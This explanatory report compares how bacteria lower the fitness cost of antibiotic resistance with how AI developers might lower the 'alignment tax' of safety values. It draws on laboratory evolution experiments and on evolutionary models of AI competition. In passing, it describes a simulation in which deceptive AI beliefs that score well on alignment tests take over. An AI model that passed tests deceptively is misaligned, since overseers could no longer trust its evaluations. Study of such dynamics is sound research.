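# Lowering the cost of a trait instead of losing it: antibiotic resistance and the alignment tax

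## The question and the ideas it rests on

Antibiotic resistance is a bacterium's inherited ability to grow in the presence of a drug that would stop or kill its relatives. Without the drug, resistant bacteria tend to grow more slowly than susceptible ones, so they sometimes dwindle once doctors stop using it. In other cases, they keep the resistance and acquire further mutations that reduce this growth disadvantage.

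AI developers face a similar problem. They train their systems to be honest, for example, or to refuse requests for help with building weapons, and this training can take money and time and reduce performance. Researchers call that cost the alignment tax, "alignment" being the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. A company that bears this cost has to compete with companies that do not, and some writers have concluded that competition will eventually eliminate such values. That conclusion is most secure if the cost stays the same. If each round of development lowers the cost of the values, as later mutations do for resistance, the values might survive competition that would otherwise have eliminated them. The question is whether they would, and under what conditions.

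### A slow bacterium and a model with a lower score

Suppose a resistant bacterium leaves 90 descendants in the time a susceptible one leaves 100, and a flask with no antibiotic starts with equal numbers of the two. After 50 rounds of growth at these rates, the flask holds about one resistant cell for every 194 susceptible ones, because 0.9 multiplied by itself 50 times is roughly 0.005.

Now suppose that after ten rounds the whole resistant strain has a second mutation, which cuts the penalty from 10% to 1%. At round 50 there are about 23 resistant cells for every 100 susceptible ones. A forecast that assumed the round-one penalty would last would have underestimated this ratio by a factor of 45. The ratio is still falling, but it needs about 69 more rounds to halve again, and another helpful mutation could end the decline.

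In 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a language model trained on human feedback to follow instructions. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, writes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the first version did worse after this training on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI mixed some of the model's original training data into the new training, instead of abandoning the new training to get the scores back. This recovered most of the lost performance, and the model still followed instructions.

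### The terms from biology

A trait is any feature that an organism passes on to its descendants, and a mutation is a change in the genetic sequence that can create or alter a trait. *Evolutionary mechanisms shaping the maintenance of antibiotic resistance*, by Durão, Balbontín and Gordo, defines fitness as an organism's survival and reproductive success in a particular environment. Microbiologists usually measure fitness by growing two competing strains together and tracking how their proportions change. Selection is the process by which fitter variants become more common over the generations, whether or not anyone intends it.

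The fitness cost of a trait is how much it reduces an organism's growth or competitive success, compared with an otherwise identical competitor without it. The competitor must be otherwise identical because a resistant strain may do badly for reasons unrelated to its resistance. The cost also depends on the environment. Durão and colleagues list several resistance mutations that don't reduce fitness, or are even useful, in some settings. For example, mutations that confer resistance to streptomycin and rifampicin can help bacteria survive after an immune cell has engulfed them.

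Still, resistance commonly has a cost. Antibiotics target parts of a cell that it needs to survive, such as those that read genes and build proteins. Resistance mutations often alter these parts so that the drug no longer works on them, but the altered versions tend to do their normal job less well.

A resistant bacterium's descendants can reduce or remove the cost of resistance in several ways. Reversion restores the original genetic sequence, so the resistance is lost too. A compensatory mutation is a second genetic change that reduces the cost of the first without undoing it, often by altering another part of the same machinery. In phenotypic reversion, the original mutation remains, but a further change weakens or removes the resistance. Durão and colleagues give the example of streptomycin, where mutations in one ribosomal protein confer resistance and later mutations in other ribosomal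 proteins can make the cell sensitive again. Someone who examined only the first gene would still classify that cell as resistant.

The review counts reversion as a special case of compensation because both remove the cost. But we need to distinguish them when the question is whether a trait survives, because reversion removes the cost by removing the trait.

### The alignment tax

The forum LessWrong defines the alignment tax as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. This includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. In the same entry, a tax of zero means that alignment loses nothing, so there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the maximum tax, alignment makes the system useless, and the only choice is between an unaligned system and none.

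According to Wiktionary, the earliest known use of the term "alignment tax" is in a talk that computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. He described it as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer.

Yudkowsky had expressed a related idea in terms of time. His 2017 page on the Alignment Forum, *aligning adds time*, compares two projects with the same ideas and computers. One hurries but takes enough care to have more than a 25% chance of producing an aligned advanced AI, while the other cuts every corner. Yudkowsky argues that the careful project will normally need at least 50% longer, or two years longer, whichever is less. He supports this mostly by analogy with ordinary engineering, where rockets would be far cheaper to design if it didn't matter whether they exploded.

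That proposition rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any goal. If the thesis is right, making a system more capable does not by itself give it good goals, so someone has to do the extra work of providing them. Because two equally capable systems can have entirely different goals, it also makes sense to discuss capability separately from goal content, which is the outcomes a system works towards and the things it will not do.

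Christiano distinguished between paying the alignment tax and reducing it. In the EA Forum's summary, paying means persuading individual actors to accept the tax, or helping groups coordinate so that all their members accept it. Reducing the tax means either advancing kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or making existing kinds easier to align. Unlike paying, this changes the tax that everyone faces later. In the second version of the flask, more resistant bacteria survive because the cost of resistance has been reduced.

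### The selection argument

According to one argument, competition will remove values that put AI systems at a disadvantage. Systems with different goals compete for users, money and computing power, and the more successful ones become more common. A value that makes a system spend resources or pass up gains leaves it worse off than a rival without that value, so over enough rounds of competition the rivals take over and the value disappears.

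Commercial experience gives the middle step some support. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, which Wiktionary quotes, raises the same concern, that a tax encourages people to use more capable but less aligned models.

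Lo and Zhao (2026) model the competition mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. The competing individuals are AI instances, each a fixed quantity of computing power. Instances that inherit the same policy, for example from a shared model family or training recipe, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes roughly three months to a year. An aligned instance uses a fraction c of its resources to serve humans, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to replicate.

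If humans treat both types alike, the aligned type becomes rarer relative to the self-directed type. Lo and Zhao work through the case where c is 5% and failures that strike a whole lineage at once are rare. The ratio of the fully aligned type to the self-directed type then falls by about 5% each generation. After 50 generations, which they take as one human generation, the ratio is about 7.7% of its starting value.

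Alignment can survive in the model if humans respond to it, above all by restoring aligned instances first when a shared failure hits the lineage. Good behavior then acts as a kind of insurance for the lineage. Alignment survives because of this reward, while the cost c stays constant. The model does, however, allow AI lineages to get better at restoring themselves without human help.

The model's result depends heavily on that constant, c, as one of its formulas shows. When humans help only after failures, always recognise aligned instances, and are the only source of restoration, selection favours an aligned share of p/c, up to a maximum of 1, where p is the probability of a shared failure in each generation. If p is 2% and c is 5%, the favoured share is 40%. If c falls to 2% and p stays the same, the share is 100%. The model includes no process that would lower c, whereas in bacteria compensatory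 mutation can lower the cost of resistance.

Some people think AI companies are also under pressure to lower the alignment tax. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, grants that companies are racing to release more capable models, but argues that the race has also given them strong incentives to build better alignment tools. If he is right, competition lowers the tax but also puts companies that bear it at a disadvantage. But an incentive to build better tools doesn't show that the tools lower the tax of keeping a given value, and a company under the same pressure could also keep only the values that help sell its products.

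### How the two cases line up

The comparison pairs the following things.

| In bacteria | In AI development |
|---|---|
| Antibiotic resistance | A value or safety trait |
| Growth penalty | Alignment tax |
| Compensatory mutation | An engineering improvement that lowers the tax and leaves the trait in place |
| Reversion | Removal of the trait |
| Antibiotic | Whatever rewards having the trait, such as customer demand or legal liability |

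The counterpart of phenotypic reversion is a model that still goes through safety training but whose behaviour shows less and less of its effect. The susceptible strain in the flask corresponds to a trait-free rival, a competitor already present that never had the value and so never bore its alignment tax. Because of such a rival, a developer can greatly reduce the tax and still be at a disadvantage against a company that left the value out.

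Christiano's two responses to the alignment tax, paying it and reducing it, also have counterparts in bacteria. Paying the tax depends on something like the antibiotic, a pressure that makes the trait worth its cost without lowering that cost. Reducing the tax corresponds to compensation. In bacteria, the pressure can help compensation happen. Durão and colleagues point out that resistant mutants become very numerous during a long course of antibiotics, and a large population makes compensation during the treatment more likely. By the time the drug is gone, resistance may already have a low cost. A period in which customers or governments insist on safe systems might similarly help reduce the alignment tax, by giving developers a reason to keep working on it.

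Nobody seems to have drawn this analogy in print, so this report assembles it from two literatures. Biologists have described in detail how the fitness cost of resistance falls. Evolutionary models of alignment include Lo and Zhao's and *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026), which simulates populations of beliefs under repeated alignment testing. Each belief has one value for how it scores on the test and another for its actual effects, and deceptive beliefs can take over when selection is based on test performance. The nearest thing to a precedent comes from online discussions of evolution and machine learning, where people have compared models trained to withstand hostile inputs, which often perform worse overall, to resistant bacteria, which are outcompeted when there is no antibiotic. That comparison covers the cost of the trait but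 not how the cost later falls.

The comparison covers only how common a costly trait becomes, and how its cost changes, when carriers compete with non-carriers over many rounds. It does not cover whether the trait is good. A compensatory mutation is bad for a hospital because resistance harms people, but the equivalent change in AI would be welcome because people want to keep the AI trait.

Another difference is that engineers look for improvements, whereas mutations arise regardless of what a bacterium needs. This might make the cost of a trait more likely to fall in AI than in bacteria. It might equally make the trait more likely to be lost, because a developer can try to remove an unwanted value, while a bacterium's descendants revert to susceptibility only if one particular change happens to occur.

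Selection in a population needs only variation, inheritance and unequal success, and the AI industry has all three. Finished models and the companies behind them compete, and code, data and training methods are passed on. Some people who work on machine learning distrust all evolutionary analogies because they think facts about how neural networks learn are a better guide than facts about genes. This is a good objection to using natural selection to predict what a single training run will produce, but a weaker one to comparing one population with another.

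## How bacteria keep resistance while its cost falls

### Streptomycin and the ribosome

Bacteria make their proteins on ribosomes, structures of RNA and protein that read a copy of a gene and join amino acids into a chain. The antibiotic streptomycin attaches to the ribosome near where new amino acids arrive. This slows protein production and causes more errors.

A change to one amino acid can make a bacterium resistant to streptomycin. The K42N mutation replaces lysine with asparagine at position 42 of the ribosomal protein S12. In *Antibiotic resistance increases evolvability and maximizes opportunities across fitness landscapes*, Spagnolo and Dykhuizen (2026) found that 2 to 4 micrograms of streptomycin per millilitre stopped their sensitive strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from growing, but it took more than 1,000 to stop strains with K42N.

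The altered K42N ribosome makes fewer mistakes than a normal one, but it also adds amino acids more slowly, which slows the cell's growth. Later mutations in other ribosomal proteins can bring the speed back to normal or close to it (Maisnier-Patin and Andersson, 2004, *Adaptation to the deleterious effects of antimicrobial drug resistance mutations*). Most of these mutations affect the proteins S4 and S5, at or near the surface where the two meet, and probably loosen the rigid shape that makes the K42N ribosome slow. Some mutations in S4 and S5 make an otherwise normal ribosome less accurate, but in a K42N ribosome the two faults roughly offset each other, and streptomycin still has little effect.

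By 2004 researchers knew of 35 amino acid substitutions that compensate for K42N, one of them in S12 itself. The same substitutions kept appearing in separate experiments, which suggested that there were only about 50 in total. Most of them restored only part of the lost fitness.

Some resistance mutations need no compensation. *The biological cost of antibiotic resistance* (Andersson and Levin, 1999) describes one that puts arginine at position 42 of S12 instead of asparagine. Bacteria with this mutation resist high concentrations of streptomycin at no measurable fitness cost. The cost therefore depends on the particular mutation rather than on resistance itself.

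### Rifampicin and RNA polymerase

Rifampicin, one of the main drugs against tuberculosis, blocks RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. It binds to the enzyme's β-subunit and stops the enzyme shortly after it begins a new RNA strand. Hughes and Brandis (2013), in *Rifampicin Resistance*, report that 96% of unrelated resistant tuberculosis samples had mutations in one short stretch of *rpoB*, the gene for this subunit. The stretch encodes a region close to the enzyme's catalytic centre, so a mutation that protects against the drug can easily disrupt copying too. For example, some *rpoB* mutations make the enzyme bind less tightly to the DNA at the start of the genes for ribosomal RNA.

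Compensatory mutations can occur in *rpoB* itself or in *rpoA* and *rpoC*, the genes for other subunits of the enzyme. Hughes and Brandis describe an experiment on *Salmonella* with a costly *rpoB* mutation. Faster-growing strains appeared within 60 generations. About half had a second mutation in *rpoB*, and the rest had one in *rpoA* or *rpoC*. Rebuilding each combination confirmed that the second mutation was enough to make up for the cost. Almost none of these mutations noticeably changed the level of resistance. With fluoroquinolones, another family of drugs, some compensatory mutations even increase resistance, so selection for faster growth alone can make bacteria more resistant.

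The same genes also mutate in bacteria that infect patients. In a set of tuberculosis strains from Russia, all 26 rifampicin-resistant strains had a known resistance mutation in *rpoB* and at least one further mutation in *rpoA*, *rpoB* or *rpoC*. At most one of the seven susceptible strains had a mutation in these genes, and that mutation arose before resistance did. This is weaker evidence than the *Salmonella* experiment, because tuberculosis bacteria are hard to modify and researchers have mostly inferred what the extra mutations do.

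Resistant mutants vary widely in how much cost they have to compensate for. Reynolds (2000), in *Compensatory evolution in rifampin-resistant Escherichia coli*, measured 28 independent rifampicin-resistant mutants in the absence of the drug and found costs from 0 to 28% per generation, with a median of 6.4%. After 50 generations, the ratio of a resistant strain to a sensitive rival would fall to about 3.7% of its starting value at the median cost, and to less than a ten-millionth of it at the highest cost.

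Reynolds found no relationship between a mutant's cost and how resistant it was, so even a strongly resistant strain can have a low cost. Selection can therefore also reduce the average cost of resistance without compensatory mutations, because the resistant strains with the lowest costs can displace the others. Lenski (1998) draws this conclusion in *Bacterial evolution and the cost of antibiotic resistance* from work on rifampicin resistance in another species, *Bacillus subtilis*, where the cost also depended on which strain received the mutation.

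### Letting resistant strains evolve

Researchers test whether bacteria reduce the cost of resistance or lose the resistance by growing a resistant strain for many generations, then measuring its fitness and resistance. Schrag and Perrot (1996), in *Reducing antibiotic resistance*, did this with *E. coli* that had mutations in *rpsL*, the gene for ribosomal protein S12. They grew the bacteria without streptomycin, so resistance gave the bacteria no advantage.

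After 180 generations the cost was much lower, and the level of resistance had not changed significantly. Lenski recounts that the new mutations lay outside *rpsL*, and that ribosomes were again adding amino acids at roughly the same speed as in the sensitive ancestor. In a follow-up, *Adaptation to the fitness costs of antibiotic resistance in Escherichia coli*, Schrag, Perrot and Levin (1997) put the initial costs of the resistance mutations at 14% and 18% per generation.

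Sensitive cells didn't take over, even though a cell that reversed its *rpsL* mutation would have recovered all of its lost fitness at once, while most compensatory mutations recover only part. Levin, Perrot and Walker (2000), in *Compensatory mutations, antibiotic resistance and the population genetics of adaptive evolution in bacteria*, investigated why, using computer simulations, further evolution experiments and DNA sequencing. They worked with low-fitness *rpsL* mutants, some with compensatory mutations and some without. Their results supported the explanation that compensatory mutations arise more often than reversions, and that the rare cell that does revert can easily be left behind when only a small sample of cells goes into each fresh flask.

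Bacteria with other resistance mutations also often adapted to the cost without losing their resistance. Andersson and Levin tabulated ten cases of bacteria adapting to the cost of a resistance mutation, in laboratory media, in mice and in human patients. The bacteria kept their resistance in seven cases. In one case, *Salmonella* in mice became sensitive again to the drug fusidic acid. The other two cases, which also involved fusidic acid, had mixed outcomes.

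The location of the compensatory mutations depended on the environment. Streptomycin-resistant *Salmonella* acquired them in *rpsL* itself when evolving in mice, but in the genes for S4 and S5 when evolving in laboratory medium. Lenski notes that most of the resistant *Salmonella* mutants had lost the ability to cause disease in mice. Compensation restored that ability, and the bacteria remained resistant.

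Pal and Andersson (2024), in *Bacteria can compensate the fitness costs of amplified resistance genes*, studied the cost of a different route to resistance, making extra copies of a resistance gene. They took four bacterial strains from patients, from three species, that become resistant this way. As they raised the drug concentration, the number of copies rose 20- to 80-fold, and growth fell to about 60% of normal. They then grew 16 of these mutants, in three separate lines each, for another 100 generations with the drug still present.

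Most lines recovered some or all of their growth rate and had fewer copies of the gene, yet they remained highly resistant. Sequencing showed new mutations elsewhere in the chromosome, many of them in genes already known to affect resistance. Pal and Andersson rebuilt four of these mutations in laboratory strains and found that each one increased resistance. On their own, the mutations reduced growth by only 2–4%, compared with about 40% for the extra copies.

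In this case the bacteria partly replaced one means of resistance with another that burdened them less. This goes beyond compensation in the strict sense, because most lines undid some of the original change while staying resistant. It would be like a developer replacing a slow safety filter with a faster method that produces the same refusals. The antibiotic probably mattered a great deal, since a cell that had only dropped its extra copies would have had little chance of surviving the drug.

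Spagnolo and Dykhuizen's experiment complicates the standard explanation. Their K42N strains were initially about 8% less fit than the sensitive ancestor. The researchers grew some of these strains in flasks with streptomycin, moving a hundredth of the culture to fresh medium each day. As in earlier experiments, the bacteria acquired mutations in the genes for S4 and S5. The mutations did not affect resistance, and the bacteria became about 2% fitter than their resistant ancestor. If these fitness effects multiply, the bacteria were still about 6% less fit than the sensitive ancestor.

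The mutations appeared where the standard account predicts, but their effects were different. With streptomycin present, the evolved strains produced less working protein than their resistant ancestors, and their maximum growth rate did not increase. The length of time they spent growing exponentially did recover. Without streptomycin, two of the three flask strains did produce more protein, although they had evolved with the drug. So the claim that compensation lowers the cost of resistance is better supported than the claim that it always does so by speeding up the ribosome.

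### How compensation can lock resistance in

A compensatory mutation does more than reduce the pressure to lose resistance. It can also make losing resistance harmful.

Schrag and colleagues tested this by comparing compensated resistant strains with strains that had the same compensatory mutations but a normal, sensitive version of *rpsL*. Researchers can make such a pair by using a virus to carry either version of the gene into the evolved bacteria. Even without streptomycin, the sensitive strains had a disadvantage of 4–30% per generation relative to the resistant ones. The compensatory mutations helped a ribosome with an altered S12 and harmed one with a normal S12.

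The following figures illustrate the problem. The resistance mutation reduces fitness by 14%, as in one measured case. The compensated strain's fitness of 0.97 is an assumption. The last figure assumes a 15% disadvantage, which is within the measured range.

| Strain | Fitness without the drug |
|---|---|
| Sensitive, no compensatory mutation | 1.00 |
| Resistant, no compensatory mutation | 0.86 |
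| Resistant, with compensatory mutation | 0.97 |
| Sensitive, with compensatory mutation | 0.82 |

Undoing the resistance mutation raises fitness from 0.86 to 1.00 before compensation, but lowers it from 0.97 to 0.82 afterwards. Undoing the compensatory mutation first also lowers fitness, from 0.97 to 0.86. The compensated strain could return to 1.00 by undoing both mutations, but a cell that has undone only one is less fit than its neighbours, and its descendants will probably die out before the other change happens.

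This lock-in stops a resistant population from turning back into a sensitive one, but it doesn't stop a sensitive strain from invading from elsewhere. As Lenski points out, the original sensitive strain could do so, and with neither mutation it is still the fittest in the table. The compensatory mutation also protects only the altered *rpsL* gene, so phenotypic reversion is still possible.

Lock-in can also involve several resistance mutations at once. In *Multidrug-resistant bacteria compensate for the epistasis between resistances*, Moura de Sousa, Balbontín and colleagues (2017) studied *E. coli* that resisted both rifampicin and streptomycin. The two resistance mutations lowered fitness by 6% and 3% separately but by 27% together, three times the sum, because each made the other's effects worse. After only five days of evolution without either drug, the doubly resistant populations had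 on average recovered most of the lost fitness.

Some of the compensatory mutations were useful only in bacteria with both resistances. They were neutral or harmful in sensitive bacteria and in bacteria with just one resistance. A cell that lost one resistance would therefore lose the benefit of such a mutation too. But some of the populations studied also contained sensitive cells, so compensation did not always happen soon enough, or completely enough, to preserve resistance.

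In one case, resistance changed from a disadvantage to an advantage. Lenski describes an experiment he did with Bouma on *E. coli* carrying a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome, with genes for resistance to tetracycline and chloramphenicol. At first the plasmid reduced the bacteria's fitness. They grew the bacteria for 500 generations with chloramphenicol, which prevented cells without the plasmid from taking over, and then removed the plasmid from some of the evolved bacteria.

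With no antibiotic present, the evolved bacteria did better with the plasmid than without it. Later work traced the benefit to the tetracycline resistance gene, even though the experiment had used no tetracycline. Lenski says the reasons for this benefit were not fully understood. The chloramphenicol resistance gene still reduced the bacteria's fitness.

Resistance can last a long time without the drug. Around 1966, researchers selected a strain of *E. coli* for streptomycin resistance, and its descendants later became the starting point for a long-running evolution experiment. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (2019) reports no change in streptomycin susceptibility in any of the bacteria tested, even after 50,000 generations. Either lock-in or a resistance mutation with very little fitness cost in that environment would explain this.

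An AI value would be locked in like this only if later improvements to the model depended on it, so that removing it made the model worse at other things. Reducing how much the value hurts performance would not be enough, because a developer could still remove it to recover whatever small loss remained.

### Compensation and general improvement

A resistant strain can also recover its lost growth through mutations unrelated to resistance. A mutation that improves sugar absorption, for example, helps both resistant and sensitive bacteria.

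Suppose a resistant strain has a fitness of 0.90 and its sensitive rival 1.00. A mutation that makes either strain 20% fitter would raise the resistant strain to 1.08, so it would appear to have no disadvantage compared with the original sensitive strain. But if the sensitive strain acquires the same mutation, its fitness rises to 1.20, and the resistant strain is still 10% behind. A compensatory mutation that raised the resistant strain to only 0.99 would leave it slightly less fit than the original sensitive strain, but would reduce its real disadvantage to 1%.

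Maisnier-Patin and Andersson describe two tests that help distinguish these cases. Researchers can let the sensitive strain evolve under the same conditions and see whether it acquires the same mutations. They can also put the mutations directly into a sensitive strain. If the mutations are specifically compensatory, they should not appear in the first test or increase fitness in the second.

Qi, Toll-Riera and colleagues (2016), in *The genomic basis of adaptation to the fitness cost of rifampicin resistance*, used the first of these tests on *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects people with weak defences. They started with eight rifampicin-resistant *rpoB* mutants with different fitness costs and let three populations of each evolve for 300 generations without the drug. Twelve populations of the sensitive ancestor served as controls and evolved for the same number of generations.

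By the end, the resistant populations were about as fit as the original sensitive strain. Compensation explained only part of this. The most common changes were in *lasR*, a gene that helps bacteria coordinate with their neighbours. Mutations that disabled it appeared in 71% of the resistant populations, but also in 33% of the controls, so they were not specific to resistance. In three resistant strains, a *lasR* mutation increased fitness by 16% to 32%.

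Mutations in the RNA polymerase genes, by contrast, appeared only in the resistant populations. One was a reversion, and the rest seemed to be compensatory. They were concentrated in populations whose resistance had initially caused a large loss of fitness. Nearly all the bacteria descended from the two mutants with the largest loss had such a mutation, while those descended from a mutant with a small loss had none.

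Qi and colleagues had predicted this from how often the two kinds of mutation arise. They estimated that a given bacterium acquires a compensatory mutation about once in a billion generations, and that generally beneficial mutations are 10 to 10,000 times more common. A compensatory mutation can make up for its rarity only if it brings a large benefit, which is possible only when resistance has a large cost. In the four populations the team followed over time, generally beneficial mutations spread first and compensatory mutations later.

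If this is right, selection for compensation should weaken as the cost of resistance falls, because there is less to gain from reducing it further. Once the cost is small, selection will mostly favor other improvements, so a resistant strain could keep a small disadvantage for a long time. An alignment tax of 1% might also persist if developers stop working on it because the same effort would bring a larger gain elsewhere.

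Qi and colleagues measured the evolved resistant populations against the sensitive ancestor, which had not evolved. Some of the sensitive controls had also acquired *lasR* mutations and would presumably have been harder to compete with. The recovery therefore doesn't show that resistance no longer had a fitness cost. Likewise, if an aligned AI model outperforms last year's unaligned one, the alignment tax may still be as large as before, because unaligned models have improved too.

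Spagnolo and Dykhuizen's work raises a similar problem. They grew K42N strains in flasks and also in chemostats, vessels with a constant flow of fresh medium. In the chemostats, the bacteria gained 3–4% in fitness without the usual compensatory mutations. Instead they had changes in genes that control glucose uptake, mainly *galS*, whether or not the medium contained streptomycin. Other researchers had already seen changes in the same system in sensitive *E. coli* growing in chemostats, so these were probably general improvements. However, Spagnolo and Dykhuizen had no evolving sensitive strain for comparison and measured the gains against the resistant ancestor, so the 3–4% doesn't show how much of the original disadvantage remained.

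But general improvement can change the relative cost of resistance. In *The cost of antibiotic resistance depends on evolutionary history in Escherichia coli*, Angst and Hall (2013) found that streptomycin resistance mutations cost less, on average, when introduced into bacteria that had adapted to a growth medium than when introduced into the same strains before adaptation. Adapting to the medium had evidently made the cells less vulnerable to the side effects of resistance, although they had not evolved with those mutations. To find out whether a general improvement has also lowered a trait's cost, researchers have to compare carriers and non-carriers that both have the improvement.

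## What decides between repair, reversal and weakening

In most of the experiments described so far, bacteria kept their resistance and reduced its fitness cost. They could also have lost the resistance through reversion, or kept the original mutation while later changes weakened its effect. Which of these happens depends partly on chance, but also on how many mutations a population produces and how much of the cost each one removes.

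In the simplest case, every member of a population carries the costly trait and no longer benefits from it, as with resistant bacteria in a flask after the antibiotic has run out. No sensitive cells remain to take over, so the outcome depends entirely on new mutations.

### The race between compensation and reversion

Compensation usually comes first, as it does with streptomycin resistance, because many mutations can compensate and only one can revert. But if a cell reverts before compensated cells have taken over, its descendants will normally displace them, because reversion removes the entire fitness cost.

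Pennings, Ogbunugafor and Hershberg (2022), in *Reversion is most likely under high mutation supply*, simulated this race in a population of 10,000 bacteria, all with a resistance mutation that lowers fitness by 15%. One mutation reverses it. Another 100 possible compensatory mutations each restore half the lost fitness, and a cell can acquire only one of these 100. Fitness is therefore 0.85 for a cell with only the resistance mutation, 0.925 for a compensated cell and 1 for a reverted one.

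Each of these 101 mutations has the same chance, μ, of occurring in a given cell in a given generation. Multiplying μ by the population size, N, gives the mutation supply, Nμ, the number of new cells with one particular mutation that appear per generation. A tenfold larger population increases the supply as much as a tenfold higher mutation rate.

Suppose Nμ is 0.01. A reversion then appears about once every 100 generations, and a compensatory mutation of some kind appears about once per generation. Most of these mutant lineages die out by chance, because each starts as a single cell. With the fitness values above, about 27% of reverted cells would leave lasting descendants. The average wait for a lasting reversion is therefore about 370 generations, and by then compensated cells will usually have taken over the population.

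The table shows how this changes with the mutation supply. The waiting times are rough estimates from the model's fitness values, and the outcomes come from the simulations.

| Mutation supply (Nμ) | Average wait for a lasting reversion | Time for compensated cells to reach 90% if none revert | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 370 generations | 105 generations | Compensation |
| 0.1 | 37 generations | 78 generations | Reversion, with some compensation |
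| 1 | 4 generations | 47 generations | Reversion, sometimes in cells that had already compensated |

Increasing the mutation supply a hundredfold makes the wait for a reversion a hundred times shorter, but compensated cells take over only about twice as fast. Even at the lowest supply in the table, compensated cells are common enough that they spend most of the takeover time outgrowing their neighbours, and more mutations do little to speed that up.

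At a mutation supply of 0.001, most of the simulated bacteria still had the full fitness cost after 100 generations, because hardly any useful mutations had appeared. At a supply of 10, nearly all the populations lost the trait. Pennings and colleagues also tried initial costs of 5% and 30%, which changed how fast the populations evolved but not the main outcomes. Reversion became more likely when there were fewer compensatory mutations or when each removed less of the cost, since compensated cells then spread more slowly.

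Even after compensation spreads, a population may later lose the trait. A reverted cell is about 8% fitter than a compensated one, so a later reversion can spread too. At a supply of 0.01, the average wait for a reversion that lasts would be about 700 generations. Pennings and colleagues expect that many compensated populations would eventually revert if followed for long enough.

This prediction assumes that a cell that compensates and then reverts is as fit as one that never had the resistance mutation, which is often untrue in real bacteria. Schrag and colleagues found that compensatory mutations for streptomycin resistance harmed sensitive cells, so compensated cells tend to stay resistant. When this happens, the first mutation to spread can determine the outcome for a very long time. Otherwise, partial compensation only delays the loss of resistance.

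### When a mutation removes the whole cost

Pennings and colleagues then let a few of the 100 compensatory mutations restore fitness to 1. This made reversion much less common, especially at high mutation supply, where it had been almost certain.

When the supply of mutations is high, the reversion and the fully compensating mutations all appear almost immediately. They arise equally often and bring the same advantage, so each ends up with an equal share of the population on average. With m fully compensating mutations, the reverted share is 1/(m + 1), which is a half for one such mutation and a quarter for three.

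Selection still favours both kinds of cell over the original resistant ones, but it no longer favours losing the trait over keeping it. Going from removing half the cost to removing, say, 90% of it makes much less difference, because at 90% a reverted cell would still have an advantage of about 1.5%, which is enough for it to take over eventually in a large population.

### Normal and fast-mutating bacteria

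The simulations were meant to explain an earlier experiment by Avrani, Katz and Hershberg (2020), reported in *Adaptations Accumulated under Prolonged Resource Exhaustion Are Highly Transient*. The costly trait there was an adaptation to starvation, not antibiotic resistance. *E. coli* left for months in used-up medium had acquired RNA polymerase mutations that helped them survive in it but slowed their growth in fresh medium by about 20%.

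The researchers isolated single cells from the starved populations, grew each into a new population and moved it to fresh medium every day for 16 days, or about 100 generations. Some of these populations mutated at the normal rate, while others had a DNA repair defect that made them mutate more than 100 times as often.

One population with a normal mutation rate started with an RNA polymerase mutation that slowed its growth. It recovered nearly all of its growth rate and kept the mutation. All ten sequenced descendants had a second mutation in RNA polymerase, and eight had no other new mutation. The ten had four different second mutations among them, so compensation had happened several times.

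Four of the fast-mutating populations also recovered, but by reversion. In three of them, every sequenced descendant had lost the costly mutation, and in the fourth, nine out of ten had. Pennings and colleagues found that the normal population resembled their simulations with a mutation supply of 0.01 or 0.1, and the fast-mutating populations resembled those with a supply of 1 or 10. They also concluded that these bacteria had no fully compensating mutation available, because with even one, only about half of the fast-mutating cells should have reverted.

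The agreement is encouraging, but it rests on a single normal population, and nobody knows the effective population sizes in the experiment. Two other fast-mutating populations don't fit the pattern, because they neither recovered fully nor lost the costly mutation. Both began with more mutations (290 and 24) than the other sequenced populations from the same flasks, and they went on acquiring more. A high mutation rate produces harmful changes as well as useful ones, and Avrani and colleagues found that the populations with the most mutations recovered worst.

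### What this implies for rapid iteration

In AI development, the closest equivalent to mutation supply is the number of model variants a developer tries in each round. Suppose the developer keeps whichever variant performs best and doesn't check whether it still has a particular value. If there are many ways to reduce the alignment tax and few ways to remove the value, a developer who tries ten variants will probably find a partial reduction first, while one who tries ten thousand is more likely to find a variant that has lost the value and performs even better.

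Faster iteration could therefore make a costly value less likely to survive, even though it also produces more ways to reduce the cost. It is much less of a threat if one of those ways eliminates the cost, because a variant without the value then has no advantage. The speed of improvement therefore matters less than whether the improvements can eliminate the cost.

The model's numbers don't apply to AI. The simulated bacteria can lose the trait only through one specific mutation, whereas a developer may have several easy ways to remove a value, including leaving out the training that produced it. By the same reasoning that gives 1/(m + 1), if k different changes removed the trait and m removed its cost completely, all equally easy to find, the share that lost the trait would be k/(m + k). With three complete fixes, that share would be 25% if there were one way to lose the trait and 80% if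 there were twelve.

Developers can also deliberately look for fixes that keep the value, and reject any variant that has lost it. Rejecting those variants would have the same effect as leaving some antibiotic in the flask.

### Losing resistance while keeping the mutation

Resistant bacteria also often have more than one way to lose their resistance. In *Rapid decline of bacterial drug-resistance in an antibiotic-free environment through phenotypic reversion*, Dunai, Spohn and colleagues (2019) started with 60 strains of *E. coli* that had evolved resistance in the laboratory and chose 23 that grew without antibiotics significantly more slowly than their sensitive ancestor. These strains had 2 to 13 mutations each, and many resisted several drugs.

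The team grew six separate lines of each strain, 138 in all, for about 480 generations without any antibiotic. Fitness improved significantly in 71 lines, which the researchers then tested against 11 antibiotics. Resistance had declined in 54.8% of the 195 combinations of line and drug in which the starting strain had been resistant. They counted a decline only if the bacteria moved into a lower clinical category, for example from "resistant" to "intermediate". Because they measured resistance only in lines that had become fitter, the 54.8% figure doesn't apply to all 138.

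Dunai and colleagues then sequenced 15 of the fitter lines and found no reversions. The lines had kept their original resistance mutations and acquired new mutations elsewhere.

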